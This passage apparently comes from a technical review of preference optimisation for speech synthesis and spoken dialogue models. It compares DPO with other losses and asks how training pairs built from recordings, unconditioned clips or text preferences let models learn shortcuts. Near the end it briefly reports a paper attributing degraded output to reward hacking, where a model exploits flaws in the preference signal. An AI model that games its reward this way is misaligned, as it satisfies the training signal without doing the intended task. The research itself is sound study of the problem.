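This contradicts SpeechAlign less than it seems to. SpeechAlign's first round cut the word error rate by 7%. In the test by Hussain and colleagues, recordings cut it by 5% and ranked samples cut it by half. The DPO formula printed in the SpeechAlign paper also omits β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, the value that helped prevent the collapse here. NVIDIA's *Magpie-TTS Preference Optimization*, the guide to the system that grew out of Koel-TTS, now describes the method as a contrast between good and bad generations. It generally recommends generating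 candidates during training rather than preparing DPO pairs beforehand.

*Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*, by a different group (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues), reports a similar collapse in a model that cleans up damaged recordings. When the clean original was always the chosen side, the margin between the two sides grew far larger than in their ordinary DPO runs. The model ranked almost every pair correctly, but its output got worse. They blame a "pathological shortcut" in which the model widens the margin by making everything except the clean original less probable, however good the alternatives sound. This explanation doesn't depend on an audible artefact such as a buzz or a room sound.

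The same group ran another experiment that helps separate the effect of artefacts from the effect of training on speech unlike the model's own output. They collected preference pairs from three restoration models and trained each model on each collection separately. Both sides of a pair always came from the same model, so a trace common to all its output could not predict the label. Yet each model did best overall with its own pairs. One of them, which works by filling in masked tokens, started with a predicted quality of 4.35. Its own pairs raised this to 4.65, while pairs from the other two models took it to 4.47 and 4.32. Speech from outside the model can therefore be less effective for training even when such a trace cannot predict the label, and this may explain some of the trouble with recordings.

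### Two students, two experts and four losses

In October 2026, Vu and colleagues published the most detailed test of recordings as the chosen side. They trained two "student" synthesisers, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS. The chosen speech came from one of two "experts", either audiobook recordings from LibriTTS or synthetic speech from Qwen3-TTS. The rejected speech was the student's output from before training. Each pairing of student and expert had about 34,000 to 36,000 sentences.

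They applied four losses to the same pairs. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) depends only on the gap between the two replies, as DPO does, but gives more weight to pairs that the current model finds probable. The other two treat each reply separately. With $u=\beta\,\Delta(y)$ as the scaled shift in a reply's log-probability, the zero variant of Anchored Preference Optimization (APO-zero) uses

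$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = 1-\sigma(u_w)+\sigma(u_l)$$

This loss always falls as the chosen reply becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable. Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) also rewards raising the chosen reply's probability, but only until $u_w=\log 2$, where its loss on that reply is lowest.

Passing the recordings through CosyVoice's tokeniser had raised their predicted quality to about the level of the student's speech and removed most of their advantage in intelligibility. It had also raised their measured similarity to the target voice from 0.672 to 0.721. Much of what distinguished the recordings, both good and bad, was therefore gone before DPO began.

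Enough difference remained between the chosen and rejected speech for DPO to separate them. The table gives the results for CosyVoice with recordings as the chosen speech. The last two columns show the average change in log-probability per token, in nats (natural-log units), on a fixed set of recordings and a fixed set of the student's original outputs.

| Loss | β | Word errors, LibriTTS | Word errors, SEED test | Change for recordings | Change for original outputs |
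|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.87% | 4.27% | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 4.59% | 6.33% | −0.348 | −1.448 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 29.78% | 63.02% | −3.473 | −22.301 |
| WPO | 0.1 | 4.81% | 6.58% | −0.295 | −1.191 |
| WPO | 0.01 | 25.57% | 49.08% | −3.467 | −8.446 |
| APO-zero | 0.1 | 3.73% | 3.70% | +0.083 | −0.516 |
| APO-zero | 0.01 | 3.77% | 3.77% | +0.056 | −9.243 |
| NCA | 0.1 | 3.76% | 3.74% | +0.033 | −0.420 |
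| NCA | 0.01 | 3.67% | 3.39% | +0.061 | −7.078 |

At a β of 0.1, DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred recordings by 0.348 nats a token, which makes a typical token about 29% less probable. None of the recordings in the fixed set became more probable. The log-probability of the student's original outputs fell further, so the gap between the two sides grew by 1.1 nats a token. For a clip of 100 tokens, that adds up to 110 nats, which is multiplied by β to give a margin of 11 and a DPO loss of about 0.00002. Judged by the loss, training had succeeded almost completely, but the word error rate had risen from 3.87% to 4.59%.

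With β at 0.01, the gap has to be ten times larger than at 0.1 to bring the loss equally low, so the model can move much further from its starting point during training. The word error rate reached 29.78%. The probability of a typical token in a recording fell to about 3% of its former value, and the probability of the student's original outputs fell far more. Since both became less probable, the model must have shifted probability to other token sequences, many of them evidently unintelligible. Koel-TTS collapsed in a similar way at the same β.

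Training on the same pairs with APO-zero and NCA avoided this damage, and word error rates ended slightly below the starting point. At a β of 0.1, the two losses made 99.8% and 96.0% of the recordings more probable, respectively. Any artefact that predicted the label was available under all four losses, so artefacts alone can't explain why DPO and WPO did so badly. A large drop in the probability of the rejected speech can't explain it either, because at a β of 0.01 APO-zero lowered the probability of the original outputs more than WPO did, yet its word error rate was 3.77%, compared with 25.57% for WPO.

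The other results don't show that a fall in the probability of the chosen speech generally ruins a model. With Qwen3-TTS as the expert, DPO lowered that probability nearly as much, by 0.318 nats a token, yet CosyVoice made fewer word errors on both tests. With GPT-SoVITS, APO-zero made the recordings more probable, by 0.138 nats a token, but the word error rate rose from 9.50% to 11.78% on LibriTTS while falling from 4.27% to 3.83% on SEED. DPO did the most damage to GPT-SoVITS on LibriTTS, where the word error rate rose to 18.12%.

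### Half-recorded clips

Vu and colleagues also tried chosen clips that combine recorded and synthetic speech, which they call bridges. They kept the first 60% of a recording's tokens for CosyVoice, or the first 40% for GPT-SoVITS, and let the student generate the rest. The later part of the chosen clip then comes from the same source as the rejected clip, so fewer tokens could reveal which clip is the chosen one. In a second stage, they went back to whole recordings and paired them with new samples from the partly trained student.

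This reduced the damage from DPO. CosyVoice's word error rate on LibriTTS was 4.26%, compared with 4.59% when using whole recordings throughout. For GPT-SoVITS, it was 9.50% compared with 18.12%. However, neither student performed better than it had before preference training.

With Qwen3-TTS as the expert, CosyVoice's word error rate on a set of 1,000 sentences fell from 3.91% to 3.19% in the first stage, then rose to 4.23% in the second. Using whole clips from an outside source doesn't seem to explain the rise on its own, because training on whole Qwen3-TTS clips from the start gave 3.30%. The second stage also changed the rejected speech and reset the optimiser, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

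All of these results come from automatic scores for English sentences of four to ten seconds. Vu and colleagues did not run listening tests. They warn against reading much into small differences, but that warning doesn't apply to large ones, such as the rise to 29.78%.

### What could separate recordings from synthetic speech

Tian's model learned to rank its pairs quickly, which is good evidence that a consistent cue exists. None of these studies identifies the cue, because none removed a candidate from the pairs and trained again. It could be an acoustic artefact, such as room sound that survives the tokeniser. This is more plausible for the synthesisers of Tian and colleagues and Hussain and colleagues, whose losses cover every codebook, than for SpeechAlign.

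A human reader may also vary pace and pitch more than a synthesiser does, and a model could use this difference in delivery to tell recorded speech from synthetic speech. This would be the useful difference to learn, but it would be odd for a model that had learned only this to start getting words wrong.

The cue could also be how predictable the tokens are. Vu and colleagues measured the average negative log-probability per token before training, where a higher number means that the student finds the speech less predictable:

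| Student | Recordings | Qwen3-TTS speech | Student's own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | 2.73 | 2.26 | 2.51–2.53 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 5.52 | 5.09 | 4.88–4.89 |

Recordings were the least predictable for both students. A model could widen the gap without recognising a microphone or a human way of speaking, just by spreading its probability more evenly over the possible tokens. This most reduces the probability of tokens it used to favour, which are more common in its own output. The model would also choose wrong sounds more often, which fits the rise in word errors. This explanation is consistent with DPO doing better with Qwen3-TTS speech than with recordings on LibriTTS for both students, but two students and two experts are far too few to establish it.

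The tests are a reason to distrust a widening margin, but they do not prove that the models learned synthesis artefacts. Artefacts on only one side of the preference pairs, distance from the student's own speech, and a loss that tolerates falling probabilities could each have contributed to the results.

### The case for recordings

Ranking a model's own samples can only select from what the model already produces. If it speaks "I'm sorry" ten times and all ten versions are bland, the best-ranked one is still bland. A recording of someone who means it may contain a catch in the voice or a hesitation before the second word that no available synthesiser would produce. One reason Vu and colleagues give for using outside speech is that it can supply examples missing from the student's own samples.

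The published comparisons would probably have missed such an advantage, because they scored mainly word errors, voice similarity and predicted sound quality. A model that had learned to pause like a person might have scored no higher on these measures. In two of the comparisons, the ranked samples had also been chosen using some of these same criteria. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that prosody, accent, naturalness and artefacts are hard to measure automatically.

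The recordings also probably had little of this advantage. The text-to-speech tests took them from audiobooks, in which one person reads prepared text, often in a fairly even manner, and none used recorded conversation. Listeners no longer reliably prefer human recordings of such isolated sentences to synthetic speech. In the 2024 SpeechAlign test, they gave recordings 4.40 for quality and the untuned synthesiser 3.20. In a separate test a year later by Hussain and colleagues, listeners gave recordings 3.94 for naturalness and the larger Koel-TTS model 4.06. Always labelling the recording as preferred therefore made more sense for SpeechAlign's untuned synthesiser than it would for Koel-TTS.

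Conversation may be different, since timing and tone depend on what the other person has just said. But recorded conversations also have more overlapping speech, room noise and variation in microphones, so cues found on only one side of each pair would probably become stronger along with the differences in delivery. Expressive material may not solve the problem either. Vu and colleagues cite a study of laughter and other non-verbal sounds in which recordings could also be less effective than synthetic speech as the chosen side. Reward models trained on human against synthetic dialogue may also learn to score clips by whether they are recorded or synthetic.

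A developer can use recordings without making them the chosen side of every pair, for instance by training the model to imitate them first and then ranking its own samples. In SpeechAlign, the imitation stage brought no benefit and raised the word error rate from 7.2% to 8.0%. Tian and colleagues found only a marginal benefit from imitating their best-ranked samples instead of recordings. SpeechAlign's model had already trained on the same audiobook collection, so its result is weak evidence about imitating new recordings of conversation. For developers who do want recordings on the chosen side, the results for CosyVoice favour APO-zero or NCA over DPO. The results for GPT-SoVITS were mixed, so this choice still needs checking on the developer's own model.

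## Conditioned against unconditioned speech: laughter, emotion and emphasis

When one synthesiser produces both replies in a pair, the model can no longer identify the chosen reply by traces of a microphone or room. But if the developer generates the rejected reply without the dialogue history, emotion label or style mark, the two clips may still differ in more than delivery.

Nobody seems to have published a spoken dialogue model trained with DPO on exactly this pairing of conditioned and unconditioned speech, so the direct evidence comes from speech synthesis. The closest match in the 2025 review by Broukhim and colleagues is OpenOmni, but asking a synthesiser for a neutral or different emotion isn't quite the same as leaving the emotion unspecified.

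### A dialogue model that uses a plain reading as the dividing line

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks*, use a context-free reading differently, as a baseline. Their dialogue model, SASLM, writes a reply to the user's speech and speaks it several times. A TTS system also reads the reply aloud without the conversation. SASLM then scores its own spoken versions for emotion, prosody and naturalness, with a limit on word errors. Versions that score above the plain reading are treated as preferred, and those below it as rejected.

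The plain reading also enters the loss. Let $u(y)$ be the average log-probability per token of a spoken reply, $a$ the plain reading, $w$ a preferred version and $l$ a rejected one. For each prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{w}\log\frac{e^{u(w)}}{e^{u(a)}+\sum_{w'}e^{u(w')}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+\sum_{l}e^{u(l)}}$$

Training makes the plain reading less probable through the sum over preferred versions, where it is the rejected sample, and more probable through the last term, where it is the preferred one. Unlike DPO's, this loss has no reference model.

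The opposing pushes limit what the model can gain from the TTS system's artefacts. If a prompt has as many preferred versions as rejected ones, and all are as probable as the plain reading, the pushes cancel. But if there are two of each and the plain reading is less probable by 1 nat per token, the upward push on $u(a)$ is 0.84 and the downward push is 0.31, so training draws the model towards the TTS system's speech, including its artefacts. If the plain reading is more probable, the downward push is larger. Both cases are realistic, since Vu and colleagues found that CosyVoice predicted Qwen3-TTS speech better than its own output, while GPT-SoVITS predicted it worse than its own.

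With 3 billion parameters, SASLM outperformed a model ten times larger on EchoMind, a benchmark of empathetic spoken dialogue. The score is only weak evidence of what the plain reading contributed, because SASLM also has a new component that passes expressive intent from the language model to the speech generator, and it went through two stages of imitation training first.

### Whether the condition reaches the audio

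Labelling the conditioned clip as chosen assumes that the condition improved it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption with film dialogue in *Beyond Speech Captions*. They had a language model read the preceding turns and write a one-sentence style instruction for the next line. CosyVoice3 then spoke the line with and without the instruction. They compared both versions with the actor's recording and asked an AI judge which of the two suited the conversation better.

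| Style instruction | Style similarity to the actor | Judge preferred it to the actor's line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.337 | 12.3% |
| Written from the dialogue | 0.317 | 15.9% |
| Written by an audio captioning model that heard the actor | 0.287 | 7.4% |
| Written from the dialogue, after training on feedback from CosyVoice3 | 0.363 | 18.4% |

The ordinary instructions made the speech less like the actor's, but the judge rated it somewhat more suitable. The captions made it worse on both counts, although they came from a model that had heard the target recording. A developer who always marked the instructed version as chosen would probably label many pairs the wrong way round, and the number would depend on who wrote the instructions.

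Emphasis is even harder to synthesise. *Knowing What to Stress* (2026) tested synthesisers on identical sentences in contexts that call for stress on different words. No synthesiser placed the stress reliably, however it was given the context.

The condition can also change sound quality while barely changing the delivery. As a comparison for its own system, *EmpDPO* prompted Qwen3-TTS in plain language to emphasise a particular word. An emphasis detector's score for that word rose by only 0.017, about an eighth of the best system's gain, while one automatic quality score fell from 4.18 to 4.06 and another from 3.56 to 3.48. These scales aren't comparable with the emphasis score, and the quality predictors may score unusual delivery lower. Still, a preference pair made from the versions with and without the instruction would differ little in emphasis, and the chosen clip would on average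 have slightly lower predicted quality.

An AI judge can remove pairs in which the condition failed. In *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro checks that the chosen clip is more expressive and better suited to the text. The chosen clips come from a teacher synthesiser, some of them after voice conversion, and the rejected clips come from the student in training. The check can correct the labels for expressiveness, but the teacher's speech is still on the chosen side of every pair that passes. Any trace of the teacher or the voice converter that survives the tokeniser therefore predicts the label.

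### Laughter, coughs and sighs

Non-verbal sounds make the question easier to study, because a laugh is either there or not. *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares rejected clips that lack the requested sound with rejected clips that contain a poor version of it.

They first trained CosyVoice2 to imitate 573 hours of Mandarin speech whose transcripts mark 18 kinds of sound, including laughter, coughs, sighs and hesitations. The trained model generated eight spoken versions of each text in a smaller set. They ranked the versions by the number of errors in transcripts from a speech recogniser that outputs both words and sound tags. The chosen clip was the best version, the original recording, or whichever of these two had fewer errors. The rejected clip was the worst version or a synthetic version without the sound.

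Before preference training, the model's error rate was 32.8% for sounds and 2.7% for text characters. The table gives the rates after DPO alone and after DPO with an added term that trains the model to imitate the chosen clip. Extra sounds count as errors, so the rate for sounds can exceed 100%.

| Chosen | Rejected | Sound errors, DPO | Character errors, DPO | Sound errors, with imitation | Character errors, with imitation |
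|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Worst version | 104.9% | 93.2% | 39.3% | 8.7% |
| Recording or best version | Worst version | 75.2% | 65.0% | 33.2% | 7.0% |
| Best version | Version without the sound | 52.9% | 22.2% | 25.6% | 3.1% |
| Best version | Worst version | 21.3% | 2.1% | 23.0% | 2.5% |

Recordings gave the worst results, even when Li and colleagues used them only where they had fewer errors than the model's best attempt. With DPO alone, the speech became almost entirely unintelligible, much as in the earlier tests of recordings. Rejected samples that left out the sound also did harm, while rejected samples that attempted it with flaws improved both error rates.

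Li and colleagues say that sound-free speech is a weak negative because their starting model rarely omits the requested sounds. This fits the argument that a model learns little from rejecting what it would never have produced, but their figures support the explanation only partly. In a comparison model trained by imitation alone, the recogniser detected 92% of the requested laughs but 72% of the coughs and 68% of the breaths, with an average of 77% over all 18 sounds. Some of the undetected sounds may have come out as a different sound, and the recogniser also makes mistakes. If the explanation is right, sound-free negatives should help more with coughs than with laughter, but the published comparison doesn't break the result down by sound.

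Weak negatives also don't explain why character errors rose from 2.7% to 22.2%, since a pair that provides little training signal should leave the model roughly unchanged. DPO was unstable in this experiment whichever pairs were used, which partly explains the rise. With flawed attempts as negatives, a second pass through the same data raised character errors from 2.1% to 30.8%. The sound-free negatives may have caused the same breakdown sooner.

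The columns with the imitation term are the fairer comparison, because that term prevented the breakdown. The gap in error rates is much smaller there, at 25.6% against 23.0% for sounds and 3.1% against 2.5% for characters. So the sound-free negatives did teach the model something about sounds. But when Li and colleagues ranked the versions with an ordinary recogniser, scoring only the words, sound errors still fell to 26.0%. Pairs that contrasted the presence of a sound with its absence therefore worked barely better than pairs ranked largely without regard to sounds. I think the word-only ranking still reflected some differences in sounds, because many of the 18 are interjections that an ordinary recogniser can transcribe as words.

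A sound-free rejected clip can also teach the model only to make the sound, whereas flawed attempts include clips with too many sounds or the wrong ones. After training on the best and worst versions, ranked by errors and predicted quality together, the number of unrequested sounds in 900 test clips fell from 211 to 124. Unrequested breaths fell from 63 to 37, but the share of requested breaths that the recogniser found also fell, from 68% to 52%.

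Eleven listeners compared this model with the one trained by imitation alone. They rated its sounds as more accurate in 17.4% of judgements and less accurate in 14.0%, and heard no difference in the rest. They had no preference on naturalness.

*Preference Optimization with LALM Feedback for Continuous Autoregressive Non-Verbal Vocalization Generation* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) also paired the best and worst of ten attempts at the same text, as ranked by an AI judge. For half of the 5,000 texts, the sound tags were inserted at random, so a laugh might fall in a sad sentence. This weakens another shortcut, in which the model guesses which sound to make from the meaning of the sentence. Human ratings rose slightly, from 2.71 to 2.80 for Chinese and from 3.07 to 3.19 for English, and ratings of audio quality did not fall.

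### Splicing a laugh into a recording

*SynParaSpeech* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and more favourable test of sound-free negatives. For each recording of natural conversation, a language model chose a suitable place in the transcript for one of six sounds, such as a laugh or a sigh. The experimenters took a random example of that sound from another collection, converted it to the speaker's voice and spliced it into the recording. They used the altered version as the chosen clip and the untouched recording as the rejected one.

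Any artefact of the splice or the voice conversion is on the chosen side here, the reverse of the usual arrangement. A model that learned these artefacts would produce audible joins or small changes of voice around its laughs. Professionals checked the clips and removed bad joins, but they could have missed a consistent trace.

| CosyVoice2 | Quality of the sounds (1–5) | Naturalness (1–5) | Audio quality (1–5) | Predicted quality | Character errors |
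|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.88 | 4.24 | 4.00 | 3.13 | 6.6% |
| Imitation of the spliced clips | 3.31 | 4.11 | 4.01 | 2.78 | 11.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 3.40 | 4.15 | 4.09 | 2.87 | 10.9% |
| Imitation and DPO together | 3.46 | 4.17 | 4.12 | 2.83 | 11.8% |

Most of the improvement in the sounds came from imitation, and DPO added little. Listeners rated naturalness and audio quality slightly higher after DPO, so there was no sign of the expected damage. Predicted quality had already dropped during imitation, so if the model picked up artefacts of the splice, it probably did so then. Bai and colleagues suggest instead that the automatic measures declined because they are designed for ordinary speech. For example, a recogniser that transcribes a laugh as "ha ha" adds character errors.

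The model did not break down here, although β was only 0.01, a value at which using recordings as the chosen side had made other synthesisers break down. This is possibly because the two clips come from the same recording. They are the same up to the inserted sound, so most of the tokens before it should match and cancel in the loss, and the room, microphone and delivery are still the same after it. Splicing confines the difference to a short stretch of audio much better than synthesising the sentence twice does. However, this explanation is untested, and the experiments also differed in their data and stopping rules.

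Li and colleagues object that these pairs encourage a sound to occur without teaching the model to produce it faithfully. This objection is correct for DPO. In this experiment, the model had to learn what a good laugh is like mostly through imitation.

### Emphasis and a drift in loudness

In *EmpDPO*, the unmarked version of a sentence has a more useful role than that of a negative. The experimenters wanted a synthesiser to stress any word that the user marks. For each text, they generated five versions with the mark and three without it. The emphasis detector scored the marked word in all eight, and the experimenters calculated each marked version's gain over the unmarked average:

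$$\delta = s_{\text{marked}} - \bar{s}_{\text{unmarked}}$$

They ranked the five marked versions by this gain and by how many of the other words stayed less emphatic than the marked one. The highest-ranked version became the chosen clip and the lowest-ranked became the rejected clip. They left the unmarked versions out of the loss and used them only to measure how emphatic the word would have been anyway, since some words attract stress without being marked.

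Both the chosen and the rejected clips came from marked text, so a trace that the mark always leaves in the audio could not predict which clip was preferred. DPO on 5,171 pairs in six languages raised the average gain from 0.069 to 0.136. Listeners' ratings of emphasis rose from 3.15 to 3.56 out of 5, while naturalness hardly changed. The original model without marks was rated 2.73 for emphasis.

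DPO alone was unstable here as well, and after about 2,000 steps the model was on its way to unintelligible speech. The experimenters therefore mixed in ordinary training on other clips, which they call replay. They tried two sources for these clips, with the same pairs, starting model and settings:

| Training | Emphasis gain | Loudness (LUFS) | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.069 | −19.7 | 4.42 |
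| DPO, replaying the chosen clips | 0.136 | −14.0 | 3.74 |
| DPO, replaying real speech | 0.136 | −19.6 | 4.34 |

LUFS measures loudness in decibels, with less negative values being louder. Replaying the chosen clips made the output 5.7 decibels louder than before DPO, nearly doubling its amplitude, and predicted quality fell sharply. Replaying real speech produced the same gain in emphasis with almost no change in loudness.

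The pairs alone can't account for the drift, because the same pairs did not cause it when the replayed clips were real speech. They may still have contributed. Stressed words tend to be louder, so the chosen clips may have been slightly louder overall than the rejected ones. DPO could then have pushed towards louder speech in both runs, with the replayed real speech preventing the drift in one of them. Measuring the loudness of the chosen and rejected clips would be a simple check.

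Repetition is another possible cause of the drift. At 64 replayed clips per step for 10,000 steps, the model would have gone through the 5,171 chosen clips more than 120 times, but through the 258,000 clips of the original training set only two or three times. A small bias in the chosen clips, or in how the model imitates its own speech, therefore had far more opportunity to build up. A run that replayed the chosen clips without a preference loss would show whether DPO was needed for the drift.

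A second quality predictor's score rose only from 3.58 to 3.59 as the speech grew louder, so a developer who relied on it would have had no warning of the problem. The danger is greater if the judge tends to rank louder clips higher.

### A wrong emotion instead of a missing one

A rejected clip can also be generated under the wrong condition. In *Conversation Context-aware Direct Preference Optimization for Style-Controlled Speech Synthesis*, Kojima, Fujita and colleagues (2025) trained a Japanese synthesiser to infer the emotion of a line from up to five preceding turns. They built the preference pairs with a separate synthesiser that takes an emotion label. For each line, it generated the chosen clip with the correct label and the rejected clip with a randomly selected wrong label.

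Both clips come from the same synthesiser and both have a label, so the presence of a label can't distinguish the chosen clip from the rejected one. One possible label was "normal", which is correct for about 36% of utterances in the collection that supplied the lines. If the 300 lines that Kojima and colleagues used had a similar mix, plain delivery was chosen in about a third of the pairs and rejected in a fifth or fewer. The model therefore couldn't lower the loss just by avoiding plain speech. With unconditioned negatives it can, because plain speech is always rejected.

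An emotion classifier's average accuracy on the synthesised speech rose from 48.45% to 67.14%, but this gain is smaller than it appears because it amounts to 29 correct clips instead of 22, out of 43. Ratings from 33 listeners barely changed, rising from 2.50 to 2.56 for naturalness and from 3.05 to 3.06 for similarity to the style of real speech, well within the margins of error.

The classifier and the synthesiser both rely on features from HuBERT, a model that learned from unlabelled speech, and the synthesiser's 64 audio codes are clusters of those features. DPO could therefore have made the codes more typical of each emotion in a way that the classifier detects but people don't. Unlike standard DPO, the loss had no reference model and averaged the log-probability over tokens. For these reasons, the experiment is better evidence that such pairs are easy to build than that they work.

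*FlexiVoice* (2026) uses the same design with human speech, taking recordings from emotion-recognition data sets in which a speaker says the same sentence in several emotions. If the instruction is to sound happy, the happy recording is the chosen clip and another, such as the angry one, is the rejected clip. The angry recording can also be the chosen clip in another pair, where the instruction is to sound angry. A neutral recording of the same speaker supplies the voice. Because both clips in a pair are recordings, this design avoids the contrast between recorded and synthetic speech.

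### Deleting the style instruction in text

In a text experiment, Zhu generated the rejected lines by leaving a fictional character's typical vocabulary out of the instruction. These lines were faithful but bland. Zhu discarded pairs in which one reply was much longer than the other, so that the model would not learn to use length as a shortcut, and trained the model both with and without copying the chosen reply's reasoning into the rejected one.

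| Training | Style | Meaning preserved | Style, counting only sentences that kept the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.656 | 0.897 | 0.610 |
| DPO with different reasoning | 0.731 | 0.860 | 0.610 |
| DPO with shared reasoning | 0.730 | 0.878 | 0.632 |

When the two sides of each pair had different reasoning, the model ranked every training pair correctly by step 60, and the margin rose from 0.26 to 3.26 by step 220. But the score in the last column did not improve. Zhu takes this as confirmation that the model had learned to tell the two sides apart by their reasoning.

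The first column complicates that reading, because the model gained as much style without shared reasoning as with it. It had therefore learned the intended change, but it lost more of the meaning. The shortcut seems to have added an unwanted change to the wanted one, much as a speech model might learn both warmth and a buzz. The test also used only 150 sentences, and the ordinary version did slightly better for one of the eight characters.

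Speech has no separate section of reasoning that can be copied from one side of a preference pair to the other. The side effects of leaving out a condition are spread through the same tokens as the delivery, so developers have to prevent them when making the clips.

### Which negatives isolate the condition

Even with better synthesis, unconditioned negatives can teach a model to sound more expressive whatever the user has said. Suppose a developer wants the model to fit its delivery to the conversation, and the expressive clip is always chosen and the plain one always rejected. The loss is $-\log\sigma(c+t)$, where $c$ is the part of the margin that comes from a good fit and $t$ is the part that comes from a general preference for expressive speech. The model can lower this loss just as well by raising $t$ as by raising $c$.

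Now suppose that the developer synthesises a line in a sad and a cheerful style, and uses both clips in two conversations. The sad clip is the chosen one in the sad conversation and the rejected one in the cheerful conversation. If $t$ is now a general liking for the sad clip, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(c+t)+\log\sigma(c-t)\big]$$

For any $c$, this loss is lowest when $t=0$. With $c=1$, a general preference of $t=1$ raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.410, whereas with unconditioned negatives it lowers the loss from 0.313 to 0.127. Crossing the clips also removes the incentive to learn any artefact that the model would favour in all conversations, such as loudness or a cleaner sound.

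The model can still learn an artefact that occurs in only one style. If the synthesiser buzzes whenever it sounds sad, the chosen response in every sad conversation contains the buzz, and the model can learn to buzz in those conversations. The developer still has to compare the styles for such differences. Plain speech should be one of the styles, and it should be the chosen response where a plain answer is right, such as when the user asks for a train time.

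For emotion and general tone, using speech from the same synthesiser under the wrong condition as the rejected side isolates the conditioning best in principle, but the only direct test of it here is tiny. The evidence is better for rejecting flawed attempts under the same condition. This suits laughter and emphasis because an automatic detector can locate the errors. However, the detector also determines how the two sides differ, so they may differ in any irrelevant feature it responds to.

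When the condition is dialogue history, training against flawed readings has so far brought only small gains. For *Bridging Data, Reasoning, and Alignment*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled ten readings of each line with the same history, had an AI judge pick the best, and paired it with the others. The judge's overall score rose from 3.79 to 3.81 with DPO, and to 3.82 with an added imitation term. The paper attributes a slight loss of intelligibility and sound quality under DPO alone to reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the preference signal. But its figures show this loss only relative to the run with the imitation term. Relative to the model before DPO, word errors fell from 3.03% to 2.98% and predicted quality rose from 3.00 to 3.01.

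Unconditioned speech is most useful as a baseline for checking whether the condition changed the audio. Rejecting it in training may be worthwhile in one case. Li and colleagues started from a synthesiser that already made most of the sounds, whereas Wang, Wei and colleagues describe dialogue models that recognise the user's feelings but still answer in a flat voice. Flat replies are a real error for such a model, so rejecting them could improve it considerably. The developer could take them from the model's own output, which would also keep an outside synthesiser's artefacts off the rejected side.

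## The same synthesiser on both sides: Slam and the alignment of Moshi

To improve what a model says, a developer can take two text replies, one preferred over the other, and have the same synthesiser read both aloud. Most artefacts then don't predict which reply was preferred. Two projects from 2025 built pairs from text preferences. Slam used a single synthesiser throughout, while the project on the dialogue model Moshi may have matched only the voice.

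Two projects from 2025 built speech preference pairs from text preferences. Slam used a single synthesiser for both sides of each pair, while the project on the dialogue model Moshi may have matched only the voice.

### Slam

Maimon, Elmakies and Adi (2025), in *Slamming*, set out to train a speech language model on one graphics processor in 24 hours. Their model, Slam, continues a spoken passage but does not hold a conversation. They finished its training with DPO on 47,000 pairs made from SWAG, a text benchmark in which a system reads a video caption and picks the next event from four endings. In an example from *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a woman sits down at a piano, and in the right ending she puts her fingers on the keys. Maimon and colleagues used the synthesiser Kokoro to turn the texts into speech in four voices, with the right ending as the chosen side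 and a wrong one as the rejected side.

Slam has no text stream, so its DPO loss covers audio tokens. The tokens come from HuBERT and largely omit the speaker's identity, so even a difference in voice between the two endings would mostly disappear before training.

The table shows the effect of DPO on the larger version of Slam. In the first three tests, the model has to assign a higher probability to the right spoken version than to the wrong one.

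| Test | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence | 58.5% | 61.1% |
| Right or wrong ending to a story | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| Right ending or one from another story | 80.7% | 84.2% |
| Perplexity of generated speech (lower is better) | 67.3 | 46.6 |
| Repetition in generated speech (lower is better) | 3.25 | 3.75 |

Perplexity measures how hard the transcripts are for a text model to predict. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so some of the improvement in perplexity may come from the increase in repetition.

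Maimon and colleagues dealt with the repetition by applying a penalty of 1.1 during generation, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. The penalty changes the output but not what the model learned from DPO. They also found that more DPO could hurt performance.

The repetition could have a cause other than Kokoro. In *ASPIRin* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on Moshi's tokens also caused repetitive loops. Training only the decision of when to speak, not the choice of words, cut repeated two- and three-token sequences by more than half.

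Maimon and colleagues showed that pairs read by one synthesiser can improve a model's language. They did not evaluate acoustic quality or prosody, so their results do not show how such pairs affect the model's voice.

### The wording also has a source

Kokoro read both endings, but people wrote only the right one. The right endings in *SWAG* (2018) are real video captions, and an LSTM, a small language model of an older type, generated the wrong ones. For each caption, the researchers sampled 1,023 candidate endings and filtered them to make the wrong ones hard to detect.

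The filtering did not remove the difference. Zellers and colleagues trained BERT, a more capable text model, on the benchmark. It picked the right ending 86.7% of the time with the caption and 74.8% without it, where chance is 25%. Even with no caption and each ending's words shuffled, it scored 60.4%, so word choice alone was enough to identify the human-written ending in most cases.

Each of Slam's pairs has one wrong ending instead of three, so guessing is easier. If BERT ranks the right ending above all three wrong ones 74.8% of the time, it must rank the right ending above any particular wrong one at least that often. The earlier formula for a one-sided buzz gives a best DPO margin of 1.1 for a cue that points the right way in 75% of pairs. So Slam could have lowered its loss considerably by preferring human wording to LSTM wording, regardless of what the first part of the passage was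 about.

Slam probably learned more than a preference for human wording. That preference wouldn't help on the story tests, where people wrote both endings, yet Slam gained more than three percentage points on each test. BERT's score is also only a rough guide to what Slam could learn, because Maimon and colleagues filtered the pairs and Slam had to pick up the wording from sound.

### Turning conversations with Moshi into pairs

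Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, worked with a model that listens and speaks at the same time, so it can interrupt people or leave them waiting. They let a large number of users talk to Moshi about anything they liked, then made preference pairs from the conversations:

1. The speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the users and recorded when each word occurred. The experimenters then discarded the users' audio for privacy but kept Moshi's.
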